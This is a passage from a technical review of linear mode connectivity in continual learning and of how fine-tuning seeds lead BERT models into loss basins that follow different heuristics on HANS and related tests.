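On rotated MNIST, MC-SGD recovered 36 of the 43.5 points that separate plain sequential training from multitask training. Part of this gain comes from Stable SGD's settings, which MC-SGD used to find its sequential solutions. Compared with Stable SGD, MC-SGD gained 11.5 points on rotated MNIST, 5.2 on permuted MNIST and 3.4 on Split CIFAR-100. The comparison did not include experience replay with Stable SGD's settings, so some of the remaining gain may come from combining these two older methods rather than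 from the lines.

As intended, the loss was nearly flat along the lines from the sequential solutions to the MC-SGD solutions on rotated MNIST and Split CIFAR-100, even late in the sequence of 20 tasks. It was not as flat along the lines between sequential solutions.

### Where replay leaves a network

Ordinary replay, also called rehearsal, approximates multitask training with a handful of old examples. In *Rehearsal revealed*, Verwimp, De Lange and Tuytelaars (2021) found that the replay solution stays connected to the task 1 solution but lies at the edge of the low-loss region, although one might expect it to be near the multitask solution. They trained classifiers on five-task versions of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Mini-ImageNet (a 100-class subset of ImageNet), storing 50 to 100 examples per task.

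Along the line from the task 1 solution to the replay solution, the loss on task 1 rose steadily without a hump. This was also true after five tasks and on average over 100 runs. Replay solutions trained with different stored examples were also connected to one another. Because of the steady rise, Verwimp and colleagues describe the replay solution as in the low-loss region or on its edge.

When training on task 2 begins, the network's loss is nearly zero on the stored task 1 examples and high on the new task. Examples with a high loss produce larger gradients, so the first steps move toward the solution for task 2 alone. The loss on the stored examples then rises until the gradients from the two tasks are about equally large, and the training path bends to follow the edge of the low-loss region for task 1.

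Only the stored examples give the network information about this edge. The loss on these examples is close to the loss on all of task 1 near the task 1 solution, but the two diverge near the edge. The replay solution had almost no loss on the stored examples but lay on a ridge of high loss for the task's test data. It had overfitted to the stored examples, and this did more harm because it happened near the edge, where they were least representative of the task.

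Verwimp and colleagues added up to 20 training steps on the memory alone after each task to move the network back from the ridge. This improved accuracy, though more training on the same few examples might be expected to worsen overfitting. With 100 stored examples in total, accuracy rose from 72.9% to 82.3% on MNIST and from 25.7% to 29.8% on Mini-ImageNet. The gain on CIFAR-10, from 46.7% to 47.4%, was smaller than the variation between runs. With 1,000 stored examples, no gain exceeded 1.6 points.

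The improvement supports their account but does not prove it. Half of every ordinary training batch came from the newest task, which could bias the shared output layer toward the newest classes. The memory contains every task in equal amounts, so a few training steps on it could correct that bias and improve results, whatever the shape of the loss.

### How pretraining reduces forgetting

Pretrained networks forget less than networks trained on the same tasks from random weights. Mehta, Patil and colleagues (2021) compared the two in *An Empirical Investigation of the Role of Pre-training in Lifelong Learning*, using ResNet-18 for images and DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT, for text. They removed 267 ImageNet classes from the image model's pretraining data so that it would not already have seen the CIFAR-100 classes.

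In the table, forgetting is the average drop, in percentage points, from the best accuracy on each earlier task to its final accuracy. Sharpness is the largest relative rise in loss found close to each solution. The text and image experiments used neighborhoods of different sizes, so sharpness values are comparable only within a row.

| Tasks in sequence | Forgetting, random start | Forgetting, pretrained | Sharpness, random start | Sharpness, pretrained |
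|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five groups of Yahoo question topics | 26.4 | 9.5 | 10.4 | 8.8 |
| Five text datasets | 36.7 | 16.7 | 32.7 | 28.3 |
| Five groups of CIFAR-100 classes | 23.7 | 7.1 | 2.3 | 0.2 |
| Twenty groups of CIFAR-100 classes | 39.1 | 13.8 | 2.3 | 0.1 |
| Five image datasets | 51.5 | 38.3 | 2.1 | 0.1 |

On the five text datasets, a pretrained DistilBERT with no protection against forgetting lost less (16.7 points) than a randomly initialized one that used replay (21.6 points).

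Mehta and colleagues also measured the loss on the first two tasks along the lines from those tasks' solutions to later ones, which correspond to the third side of the triangle. The loss rose much more gradually in the pretrained networks than in the randomly initialized ones. In the example they describe in detail, from the five image datasets, the two kinds of network had moved about equally far, so distance does not explain the difference. They did not test lines to a multitask solution.

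They attribute the reduced forgetting to flatter minima, as the second-order formula would suggest. The table supports this only loosely. On the five image datasets, pretraining cut sharpness by about 95% but forgetting by only a quarter. On the five text datasets, it cut forgetting by more than half but sharpness by only 13%, or 40% when sharpness was measured in a neighborhood twice as wide. The formula depends on the curvature in the direction the network moves, which the sharpness measure may not capture because it looks for the largest rise in loss anywhere nearby.

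Their experiments with sharpness-aware minimization, which searches for flat regions of the loss, raise the same doubt. On the five image datasets, it reduced the pretrained network's forgetting from 38.3 to 25.6 points but did not reduce the measured sharpness of that network's solutions.

MC-SGD also works when training starts from a pretrained model, though it helps only when plain fine-tuning causes a lot of forgetting. On the five image datasets, it raised the pretrained ResNet-18's final accuracy from 57.2% to 81.9%, compared with 70.7% for replay. On five groups of CIFAR-100 classes, plain fine-tuning already reached 86.3%, and MC-SGD reached 86.5%.

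The effect of model size is less clear than the paper suggests. After five text datasets, larger models had forgotten less. DistilBERT lost 16.7 points, BERT-base 13.6 and BERT-Large 10.2. Mehta and colleagues say the same holds for a harder sequence of 15 text tasks, but in their own results for plain fine-tuning on that sequence, forgetting increased with model size, from 18.8 points to 19.2 and 23.4. The larger models still finished with higher accuracy because they had learned each task better when first trained on it.

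### Successive versions of a base model

Developers often update a pretrained model by continuing its pretraining on new text. In *Recyclable Tuning for Continual Pre-training*, Qin, Qian and colleagues (2023) asked whether models fine-tuned from the old and new versions remain connected. Here the pretraining is sequential, so the two fine-tuned models start from different checkpoints but share an ancestor.

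Researchers trained RoBERTa further on biomedical papers, product reviews, computer science papers and news, in sequence. They fine-tuned the original and each updated version on ChemProt, a task about how chemicals and proteins interact, and tested 25 networks along each line between the fine-tuned models' weights. Accuracy dipped slightly near the midpoint. When they replaced the updated version with a RoBERTa model pretrained separately from scratch, accuracy fell sharply in the middle.

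More pretraining did not steadily weaken the connection. During training on biomedical papers, the dip hardly changed between 2,500 and 12,500 steps. The dip was larger after training on reviews than after the final stage, on news, even though the model had by then trained for twice as long. Qin and colleagues conclude that the kind of text matters more than the amount. They suggest the news articles most resembled RoBERTa's original training data.

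In another experiment, the weight changes from a model fine-tuned from the original RoBERTa were added directly to versions of RoBERTa that had undergone continued pretraining. Accuracy dropped early in continued pretraining, then leveled off well above that of an updated version with no fine-tuning. This is a low bar, since that version had never trained on the task. The connectivity result is also limited to one task and a small model.

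### Keeping part of each update

If networks partway along the third side of the triangle have learned much of the new task and forgotten little of the old one, it may be best to stop partway. Baumann and colleagues tested this in *Task Vector Descent*. After training on one kind of data, their method keeps only a fraction λ of the change in the weights:

new weights = old weights + λ × (trained weights − old weights).

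Setting λ = 1 gives ordinary sequential training. A smaller λ gives a network on the straight line between the old and newly trained weights, and training on the next kind of data starts from that network.

Keeping only part of an update should help when the full update overshoots the point on the line where the average loss over all the tasks is lowest. Suppose this loss changes along the line by −0.6λ + ½λ², where λ is the fraction of the update kept. The full update lowers the loss by 0.10, but keeping 60% of it lowers the loss by 0.18. If the lowest point lies beyond λ = 1, keeping only part of the update does worse than keeping all of it.

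Baumann and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 model on ten kinds of text, such as legal documents and computer code. When it trained on 512 batches of one kind in a row, keeping 60% of each update improved its predictions by an average of 0.463 bits per token across all ten kinds, compared with 0.386 when keeping the full update. When the kind of text changed after every batch, keeping the full update was best.

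Using full updates with the learning rate cut to 60% did not work as well, giving an improvement of 0.412 bits. Both methods shrink the total change, but a lower rate also alters the training path. Scaling afterward preserves more of what the later steps gained from the earlier ones.

Partial updates also helped in later stages of training. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model learned four kinds of puzzle from worked solutions, seeing 32 examples of one kind at a time. With full updates, the share of puzzles it solved within four attempts rose by 30.4 percentage points. Keeping 40% of each update increased the gain to 41.5 points. Partial updates helped in reinforcement learning too.

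The advantage depended on update size. Baumann and colleagues trained another model on 200 books, one after another. Keeping only part of each update helped at the three higher learning rates but hurt at the lowest, as the simple model predicts if only large updates overshoot. Partial updates also helped a network trained from random weights, so the benefit does not require a pretrained checkpoint.

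These results show that points partway along the line are often better overall than the far end, but they don't show how the loss changes along it. The separate interpolation test on a model trained at length on math did measure accuracy along the line, but only on math, so it can't show how earlier abilities changed.

The test between Qwen2.5-7B and its Coder version covered both programming and general knowledge. At the mixture where programming accuracy collapsed, the average score on four tests of knowledge and common sense was 43.8%, compared with 68.8% and 65.1% for the two unmixed models. Both kinds of score also dipped for the two smaller pairs of Qwen2.5 models. Applying only part of an update would be a poor choice after that much additional training.

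### Measured and assumed connections in recent work

Several methods for sequential fine-tuning rely on averaging models, so they assume that the networks between two solutions work well. Baumann and colleagues describe one such method from 2025, Sequential Fine-tuning with Averaging, which periodically averages the current model with the one saved before the current task. Better accuracy after averaging is indirect evidence that one point on the line between the two models is good, but not that loss is low along the whole line.

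*AlphaWiSE* (2026), a method for models that handle several kinds of data such as images and text, checks whether two checkpoints are connected by calculating the barrier from 11 points on the line between them. The paper's reason for checking is that a common ancestor does not guarantee low loss along that line.

*FreeMOCA* (2026) reports barriers between successive solutions of a malware classifier trained with the paper's own continual-learning method. On one dataset, the barrier was 0.146 between the first two solutions and about 0.001 for several later pairs. The paper interprets this as the network reorganizing early and then training within one connected region. Near-zero barriers do not rule out forgetting.

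For language models, *GeRe* (2025) plots the loss on replayed general text and the score on a broad knowledge test across the plane through a base model and two fine-tuned versions. The plane contains the lines between all three models, but the paper uses it to judge how flat the region around them is. *Towards Continual Learning* (2026) limits forgetting by blocking changes along the dominant directions of each weight matrix. The method resembles the curvature account, but it takes the protected directions from the weights rather than from the loss on an earlier task.

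Other work suggests that forgetting scores don't measure only lost knowledge. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026), a survey, describes a study by Zheng and colleagues in which part of the apparent forgetting was recoverable because the model still had the knowledge but no longer applied it to the task. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) lists a similar finding by Kotha and colleagues, that fine-tuning shifts which task the model infers without erasing its abilities. A rise in an old task's loss along a line could therefore overstate how much the network has lost.

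The survey also cites experiments by Luo and colleagues in which forgetting increased with model size from 1 to 7 billion parameters. This finding matches Mehta and colleagues' 15-task results better than their five-task results.

The largest measurements of interpolation are in *Diffract* (2026), which continued the pretraining of models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters separately on math, code, general text and instructions. It then interpolated between the weights of pairs of models that started from the same checkpoint. When the checkpoint had seen only 20 billion tokens, the interpolated models scored below the straight line between the scores of the two original models. At 400 billion tokens they scored roughly on that line, and at 4 trillion or more they scored above it, most clearly in the larger models.

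Longer pretraining therefore made these models easier to combine, whereas Kwok and colleagues found that it sometimes made fine-tuning runs of OLMo and BERT less stable. The two results are compatible because Kwok and colleagues studied copies trained on the same task rather than models trained on different domains.

*Diffract* also trained multitask models directly on mixtures of the domains. These did better than interpolated models at every model size and amount of pretraining, so even a good line between two specialists did not yield a network as good as the jointly trained one. *Diffract* describes only lines between specialists, whereas the 2020 triangle included lines to the jointly trained model.

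## Can identical fine-tuning runs learn different rules?

Fine-tuning runs that differ only in their random seed can score almost the same on ordinary test data but very differently on unusual inputs. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) showed this with 100 copies of BERT in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*. Studies of newer language models also find differences between seeds, but each used only a handful of runs.

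### A task with a tempting shortcut

In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis (implies that it is true), contradicts it or does neither. In an example from Juneja and colleagues, the premise "The dog scared the cat" entails "The cat was scared by the dog" but not "The dog was scared by the cat."

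A model that only counts shared words can't distinguish these two hypotheses, because they contain the same seven words in a different order. Five of those words appear in the premise, so a model that answers "entailment" whenever most of the words match gets the first hypothesis right and the second wrong.

This shortcut usually works on MNLI, a standard inference dataset with 392,702 training examples. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) counted the examples whose hypothesis uses only words from the premise. The shortcut gives the right answer on 2,158 of them and the wrong answer on 261. In 133 of those 261, the premise has a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care." A model could handle these with a second shortcut that treats a missing negation as a contradiction. The other 128, about one in 3,000 training examples, count against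 both shortcuts.

### Tests that break the shortcut

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen built a diagnostic set called HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems) to find out whether models rely on such heuristics. It covers three heuristics, each a special case of the one before.

| Heuristic | Assumption | Premise | Hypothesis it wrongly accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | A premise entails any sentence made from its words | The doctors visited the lawyer. | The lawyer visited the doctors. |
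| Subsequence | A premise entails any unbroken string of its words | The senator near the lawyer danced. | The lawyer danced. |
| Constituent | A premise entails any complete grammatical unit in it, such as a clause | If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist. | The actor slept. |

HANS has 30 sentence templates with 1,000 examples each. The heuristics give the right answer on half the templates and the wrong one on the other half. HANS treats "contradiction" and "neither" as one label, non-entailment, so guessing scores 50%. Crowd workers averaged 76% and three linguists 97%. The crowd workers did about equally well on both labels, so the heuristics probably don't explain their mistakes.

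PAWS-QQP is a similar test for paraphrases. Only about 1,000 of the roughly 400,000 question pairs in QQP use exactly the same words in both questions, and 80% of those are paraphrases, so training on QQP does little to teach a model about word order. In *PAWS*, Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019) swapped words in QQP questions to make pairs such as "Can a bad person become good?" and "Can a good person become bad?" Five people then judged whether each pair had the same meaning.

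BERT fine-tuned on QQP scored over 90% on QQP but only 33% on PAWS-QQP. About 31% of the PAWS-QQP pairs are paraphrases, so a model could score nearly as well by calling every pair a paraphrase.

### One hundred copies of BERT

McCoy, Min and Linzen fine-tuned BERT on MNLI 100 times, changing only the seed. Each run lasted three passes through the data.

The finished models behaved very similarly on ordinary MNLI examples, where pairs of models gave the same answer 93.1% of the time on average. Of the 9,815 test examples, all 100 models got the same 6,526 right and the same 526 wrong. They also did well on the HANS examples where the heuristics give the right answer, with every model scoring at least 93% on each of the three parts. The models differed greatly on the HANS examples where the heuristics fail.

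| Test examples | Lowest | Highest | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 83.6% | 84.8% | 84% |
| HANS, constituent heuristic fails | 3% | 24% | 13% |
| HANS, subsequence heuristic fails | 1% | 14% | 5% |
| HANS, lexical overlap heuristic fails | 5% | 55% | 28% |
| – Subject and object swapped | 0% | 66% | 19% |
| – Extra phrase after the subject | 4% | 76% | 41% |
| – Passive premise | 0% | 4% | 1% |

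The last three rows are subcategories of the lexical overlap examples. An example with an extra phrase has the premise "The judge behind the manager saw the doctors" and the hypothesis "The doctors saw the manager."

The spread in HANS scores is too wide to come from the choice of test sentences. With 5,000 lexical overlap examples, sampling error would be less than one percentage point, but the scores had a standard deviation of 12 points. However, all 1,000 examples in a subcategory share one template, so a model may get most of them right or wrong together. A modest difference in how two models handle one construction can therefore produce a large difference in score.

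The best model scored only 55% on the lexical overlap examples, barely better than guessing, so none of the 100 had learned to use word order reliably. Every model got at least 96% of the examples with passive premises wrong, such as the premise "The dog was scared by the cat" with the hypothesis "The dog scared the cat." All the models relied on word overlap, but to different degrees. Juneja and colleagues later studied whether these differences match the basins in which the same models lie.

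Testing only one run would have been misleading. The BERT model in the original HANS paper scored 0% on examples with swapped subjects and objects, so it seemed completely unable to handle them, but fine-tuning with another seed could have produced a model that scored 66%.

A low HANS score doesn't prove that a model uses the shortcut everywhere. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) reports that models fine-tuned on MNLI scored 56.2% on HANS examples with high overlap and no entailment, but 93.6% on such examples from MNLI. The HANS examples also require understanding constructions that are rare in MNLI, such as passives.

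*UNMASK* provides more direct evidence. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa on MNLI with three seeds each, then had a language model rewrite examples to remove word overlap while keeping the correct label. Both models gave "entailment" a lower probability on the rewritten examples, so overlap itself had influenced their answers. A strict reviewer audited 50 rewritten inference examples and found that 5 no longer clearly fit their label, which could account for a little of the effect.

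### Why the data allow more than one rule

Suppose two rules do equally well on every training example except a small share p, where one is right and the other wrong. Their average losses over the whole training set then differ by

p × (loss of the wrong rule − loss of the right rule),

with both losses measured on the disputed examples. For the lexical overlap heuristic, p is 261 / 392,702, or about 0.0007. Even if the wrong rule's loss on these examples were 3 nats higher, the average loss would rise by only 0.002. The ordinary test data barely register the difference either. At the same rate, the 9,815 MNLI test examples would include six or seven disputed ones, worth about 0.07 percentage points of accuracy. The 100 models differed by up to 1.2 points on that test.

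Training therefore pulls only weakly toward the right rule, and the output layer's starting weights or the order of the examples can outweigh that pull. McCoy, Min and Linzen suggest that the loss surface has many local minima that attract the network equally. They inferred this from the models' behavior, without examining the surface.

The original HANS experiments support the view that the main problem is the data. Adding 30,000 HANS-style examples to MNLI, an increase of about 8%, made BERT very accurate on HANS. Other researchers had already found that BERT can distinguish subjects from objects, so apparently it had the necessary information but MNLI did little to train it to use that information. Ravuru and Srivastava raised HANS accuracy by up to 12.6 points by retraining only the output layer on balanced examples, which also suggests that some of the needed information was already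 in the network.

Researchers can create the same ambiguity on purpose. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) describes small models trained to classify strings of parentheses. The training data fit two rules, one requiring the parentheses to nest properly and the other requiring equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses. The string ")(" has equal numbers but does not nest properly. On strings like this, a model that checks nesting scores 100% and one that counts scores 0%, and training produced models of both kinds.

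Even when the data are ambiguous, the fine-tuning seed may have little effect on how a model generalizes. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) pretrained small transformers on artificial statements about the positions of cities, then fine-tuned seven of them on a new geometry task, using 14 data orders for each. Most models gave similar results on unfamiliar combinations of cities whatever the order, and only those on the border between generalizing and failing varied much. The pretraining seed had a larger effect. BERT may be a borderline case for word order, which would explain why its fine-tuning seeds made such a difference, but the experiment did not test this.

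### Seeds in later fine-tuning studies

In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning*, Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025) fine-tuned RoBERTa-large with five seeds on each of 13 language tasks. On QQP, accuracy averaged 92.0% with a standard deviation of 0.07 points, yet two runs typically disagreed on 4% of the examples. On one version of RTE, a small inference dataset, accuracy averaged 69.6% with a standard deviation of 18 points. Some of those runs probably failed to learn the task at all, rather than learning a different rule for it.

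One of the study's main examples can't be right. For MRPC, a paraphrase task, the study reports that accuracy averaged 90.3% but that two runs were both correct on only 52.3% of examples. Two models with that average accuracy must both be correct on at least 80%. The study also left out MNLI and had no out-of-distribution tests, so it neither confirms nor contradicts the HANS result.

Some differences between seeds are only noise from a small test set. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) fine-tuned two sizes of BERT on MRPC 1,000 times each. BERT-base's error rate had a standard deviation of 0.80 points between runs, but the paper estimates it would be 0.21 points on an unlimited supply of similar examples. For BERT-large, the standard deviation was 2.24 points on the test set and an estimated 2.08 on unlimited examples, so most of the variation was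 real.

Experiments on newer language models also find that the seed matters:

- *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) fine-tuned models five times each on the same data. In the most extreme case, a Llama model with about a billion weights had a harmfulness score anywhere from 0.73 to 0.82, depending on the seed.
- *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reran one fine-tuning recipe with different seeds and tested the results on 1,000 questions. Scores varied about twice as much as the ±3.4 points expected from the choice of questions.

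*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) used three seeds to study cognitive biases and says such comparisons are rare because fine-tuning large models is expensive. None of these studies repeats the 100-run experiment on a current model or checks whether runs with equal ordinary accuracy follow different rules.

### Whether one test predicts another

A run that does well on HANS may not have learned a better rule for inference in general. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OPT and OLMo2 models with 2.7 to 32 billion weights on MNLI or the similar SNLI dataset. They tested checkpoints from throughout each run on seven other inference datasets, including HANS.

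Better models tend to do better on every test, which would make any two tests look related. To remove this effect, the researchers predicted each out-of-distribution score from the checkpoint's in-distribution accuracy and subtracted the prediction from the actual score. They found no stable pattern in how these differences correlated across tests, as the same two tests could be correlated positively in one model and negatively in another. OPT-30B, fine-tuned on SNLI, scored 86.0% on MNLI but 49.7% on PAWS, where guessing gives 50%.

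The main experiments used only 128 training examples, and some models barely learned the task. OLMo2-13B reached just 61.2% on MNLI after training on it. The correlations also compare different points within a run, not finished runs with different seeds, so they don't show how the 100 BERT models would rank on other tests.

### Is HANS still hard?

HANS is still hard for small models, but the strongest models had largely solved its lexical overlap examples by 2024. *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training* (2022) had already found that both changes reduce fine-tuned models' reliance on word overlap.

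In *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested chat models by prompting them, without fine-tuning. On examples where the heuristics fail, GPT-4 scored 100% for lexical overlap, 73.5% for subsequence and 80% for constituent. LLaMA2-Chat-13B scored 42.2%, 6.0% and 0.8%.

Adding three solved MNLI examples to the prompt made some models worse. LLaMA2-Chat-70B fell from 40.7% to 3.6% on the lexical overlap examples because it began to answer "entailment" almost every time. By contrast, *Lost in Inference* (Madaan, Esiobu et al., 2024) found that Llama 3.1 and Mistral models did poorly on HANS with no examples and much better with even one. The source of the examples may explain the difference, since those in *Lost in Inference* seem to have come from HANS itself. The paper also found almost no HANS text in the pretraining data it checked, so memorization is unlikely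 to explain the improvement.

GPT-4 is now several generations old, so HANS is probably easy for the best current models, but none of these studies tested them. The small model Gemma 3 1B scored 52.3%, close to guessing, in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026). Even if a model scores well when prompted, fine-tuning it on ambiguous data could still favor different rules under different seeds.

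## Do separate basins go with different heuristics?

In fine-tuned copies of BERT, separate basins largely correspond to different heuristics. Juneja and colleagues found that a small group of BERT models that rely strongly on word overlap lies in its own basin, separated from the other models by a barrier in ordinary test loss. The link is a correlation, and they found no such grouping in RoBERTa. No one appears to have repeated the full test on a modern language model.

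The experiments used models fine-tuned from one BERT checkpoint on three tasks. Juneja and colleagues took the 100 MNLI models that McCoy, Min and Linzen had fine-tuned, and fine-tuned another 100 models on QQP and 48 on CoLA (the Corpus of Linguistic Acceptability), where the task is to judge whether English sentences are grammatical. Within each task, the runs differed only in their seed.

For each of the 4,950 pairs among the 100 models, they measured the loss at intervals of a tenth along the line between the two, using 512 randomly chosen examples that the models had not trained on.

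### Lines between the best and worst models

Juneja and colleagues began with the five MNLI models that had the highest accuracy on the HANS examples where the lexical overlap heuristic fails, and the five that had the lowest. The loss on ordinary MNLI examples had no barrier on lines between two high scorers or between two low scorers. But on lines from a high scorer to a low scorer, the loss rose in the middle and accuracy fell. A shared checkpoint was not enough to keep all the runs in one basin, although it had been in the 2020 experiment on image classifiers.

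On the HANS examples, however, the loss between two low-scoring models dropped well below its value at either end, while between two high-scoring models it dropped only slightly. The low scorers' basin therefore contains networks that handle these examples better than the two fine-tuned ones. A lower loss did not always mean higher accuracy, since a network can give the same wrong answers with less confidence.

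### The convexity gap

The barrier compares the loss along a line only with the losses at its two ends, so it can miss a hump between two low regions. Suppose that the loss at five evenly spaced points from model A to model B is

0.50, 0.30, 0.45, 0.30, 0.50.

Both ends have a loss of 0.50 and no point in between is higher, so the barrier is zero. But the loss is 0.30 at the second and fourth points and rises to 0.45 between them, so networks that went downhill from A and B would settle in different dips.

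The convexity gap includes such cases because it takes the largest barrier on any stretch of the line:

gap(A, B) = maximum over all P and Q on the line from A to B of barrier(P, Q).

In the example, the highest barrier on any stretch is 0.15, from the second point to the fourth, so the gap is 0.15. The gap is never smaller than the barrier for the whole line, because the whole line counts as one of the stretches. It is zero only when the loss never bends downward along the line.

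The difference matters for fine-tuned models because they often lie near the edge of a basin, where the loss falls as one moves inward from either end.

Juneja and colleagues define a basin in the same spirit. A convex set of networks is an ε-convex basin if, for any networks W₁ to Wₖ in it and any mixing shares α₁ to αₖ that add up to 1,

L(α₁W₁ + … + αₖWₖ) ≤ ε + α₁L(W₁) + … + αₖL(Wₖ).

Every pair of networks in such a basin has a convexity gap of at most ε. Under this definition, the networks must all lie on slopes that lead down to the same low region. The floor does not have to be level, unlike in the definition of Neyshabur and colleagues.

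### Sorting the models into clusters

With a gap for every pair, Juneja and colleagues sorted the models by spectral clustering, which works in three steps:

1. Link every pair of models, making the link stronger when the gap between them is smaller.
2. Give each model a position on a new map, so that strongly linked models lie close together. The coordinates come from the eigenvectors of a matrix that records the links.
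3. Find two centers on this map and assign each model to the nearer one.

The procedure uses only the loss on ordinary examples, so the HANS scores do not affect how the models are grouped. But it always produces as many groups as the researcher requests, even when the models do not really divide that way. Evidence for a real division has to come from the gaps, which should be small within each group and large between groups. BERT's gaps showed this pattern on MNLI and QQP.

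The table gives each cluster's average score, with the standard deviation in parentheses. F1 combines the share of the model's "paraphrase" answers that are right with the share of true paraphrases it finds. The Matthews correlation is 0 for guessing and 1 when every answer is right.

| Training task | Test | Measure | Larger cluster | Smaller cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | Ordinary examples | Accuracy | 0.844 (0.002) | 0.839 (0.002) |
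| MNLI | HANS, lexical overlap fails | Accuracy | 0.301 (0.110) | 0.096 (0.033) |
| QQP | Ordinary examples | F1 | 0.879 (0.001) | 0.872 (0.002) |
| QQP | PAWS-QQP | F1 | 0.436 (0.005) | 0.424 (0.004) |
| CoLA | Ordinary examples | Matthews correlation | 0.601 (0.017) | 0.600 (one model) |
| CoLA | Sentences from other sources | Matthews correlation | 0.537 (0.015) | 0.576 (one model) |

On MNLI, the smaller cluster has 12 models. They are half a percentage point less accurate than the other 88 on ordinary examples, but less than a third as accurate on the lexical overlap examples. The best of the 12 gets about 16% of these right.

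Models in the larger cluster that lie near the boundary behave a little more like those in the smaller one, so Juneja and colleagues also gave each model a graded position, the difference between its distances to the two centers. This position had a correlation of 0.67 with accuracy on the lexical overlap examples, ignoring the sign, which depends only on how one numbers the clusters. Position therefore accounts for about 45% of the variation in that accuracy (0.67 squared). The correlation was slightly higher, at 0.70, when they computed the gaps from the training loss, so in principle one could detect such a split without test data.

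### Which rule each cluster follows

The smaller cluster does worse on some parts of HANS, but models that do well on the examples where the constituent heuristic fails tend to belong to it. In one such example, "If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist" does not entail "The actor slept."

Juneja and colleagues see this reversal as a sign that models in the larger cluster use syntax. A model must recognize clauses to accept "The actor slept" because it is a complete clause of the premise, and a model that treats each sentence as an unordered bag of words can't do that. On this reading, models in both clusters take shortcuts, but the larger cluster's shortcut depends on grammar.

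This reading has a weakness. All the words of "The actor slept" also appear in the premise, so a model that only counted shared words would accept it too, and would fail the constituent examples just as it fails the lexical overlap ones. The smaller cluster must therefore be using some further cue. Its models may react to words like "if" that appear in the premise but not in the hypothesis, which would not require understanding clauses. The experiments did not test this. The difference is also between poor scores, since all 100 models failed most of the constituent examples.

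The clusters might instead differ in whether the models use word order at all. The subsequence heuristic depends on word order but not on grammar, so it offers a way to check this. Models that do badly on the subsequence examples tend to be in the smaller cluster, but the pattern is weaker than for the other two heuristics. Juneja and colleagues therefore prefer the explanation based on syntax.

### Paraphrases and grammar

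The QQP models also form two clusters, and a model's position between them correlates at 0.64 with its score on the word-order test PAWS-QQP. But the clusters' average scores on that test differ by only 0.012. If 31% of the pairs are paraphrases, a model that always answered "paraphrase" would have an F1 of about 0.47, higher than either cluster's average. The QQP clusters clearly differ in their losses, but the evidence that they follow different rules about word order is weak.

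CoLA takes its sentences from linguistics papers, such as "Betsy buttered the toast", which is acceptable, and "Betsy buttered at the toast", which is not. The out-of-distribution test uses sentences from a different set of papers, so a model can't do well on it just by learning the constructions discussed in the first set.

One of the 48 CoLA models accounted for every large gap, so it formed a cluster by itself. It also had the highest out-of-distribution score, 2.6 standard deviations above the average of the other 47, while on ordinary examples it was only 0.06 standard deviations below their average. If basins were unrelated to generalization, this model would have had a 1 in 48 chance of scoring highest. The result is suggestive, but it comes from a single model. Juneja and colleagues had also picked a training script for CoLA that gave more pronounced barriers than the one they used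 for QQP.

The CoLA result is the opposite of the MNLI result, where the small cluster generalizes worse on lexical overlap. Being in a rare basin is therefore not in itself a sign that a model has learned a bad rule.

### When runs become trapped

Juneja and colleagues tested whether a model in the worse basin only needs more training to reach the better one. They repeated the clustering on the QQP models after 15,000 and 25,000 steps of fine-tuning and again at the end, after 34,110. Some models in the worse cluster lay near the boundary and drifted toward the better cluster. Models near the center of either cluster moved closer to that center. They conclude that the basins trap some of the runs, and that a model's final heuristic might be predictable before training ends.

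A prediction at 15,000 steps would not be very early, because training is 44% complete by then. The standard BERT recipe also lowers the learning rate steadily toward zero, so late in training a run would not move far even without a barrier. That would explain why models stay in their cluster, but not why the central ones move deeper into it. A more direct test would be to raise the learning rate again and see which models leave their cluster.

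### Curved paths between the basins

The straight line between the two MNLI basins has a barrier, but Juneja and colleagues easily found low-loss paths with bends. Along one such path, from a model that relies on the heuristic to one that generalizes better, the loss on ordinary MNLI examples was nearly constant, while the loss on the lexical overlap examples from HANS rose to a peak. On straight lines between the clusters, MNLI loss had peaked but HANS loss had not.

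The two basins are therefore parts of one larger region of low MNLI loss, which contains many networks that follow the heuristic. Since the MNLI loss hardly changes along the path, minimizing it does little to move training from one kind of network to the other. Juneja and colleagues note that it is surprising that training so often ends at a network with the better rule.

### Could something simpler explain the clusters?

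Juneja and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.24 between the sharpness of the MNLI models' minima and their lexical overlap accuracy, so sharpness accounts for about 6% of the variation in accuracy. This is evidence against the possibility that the worse models just have sharper minima, which would make the loss climb faster on any line leading away from them.

They also replaced the convexity gap with other measures of how far apart two models are. The table compares the resulting correlations, again ignoring signs. It is based on the conference version of their paper.

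| Measure | MNLI models, HANS lexical overlap | QQP models, PAWS-QQP |
|---|---|---|
| Convexity gap | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| Ordinary barrier | 0.50 | – |
| Area under the loss curve | 0.67 | – |
| Euclidean distance | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| Sharpness of the single model | 0.24 | – |

Euclidean distance is the strongest alternative to the gap as a predictor of generalization. It predicts almost as well as the gap on MNLI and better on QQP, and it doesn't require measuring loss between the models. Perhaps generalization is related to the distance between two models, and the gap grows only because the line between them is longer.

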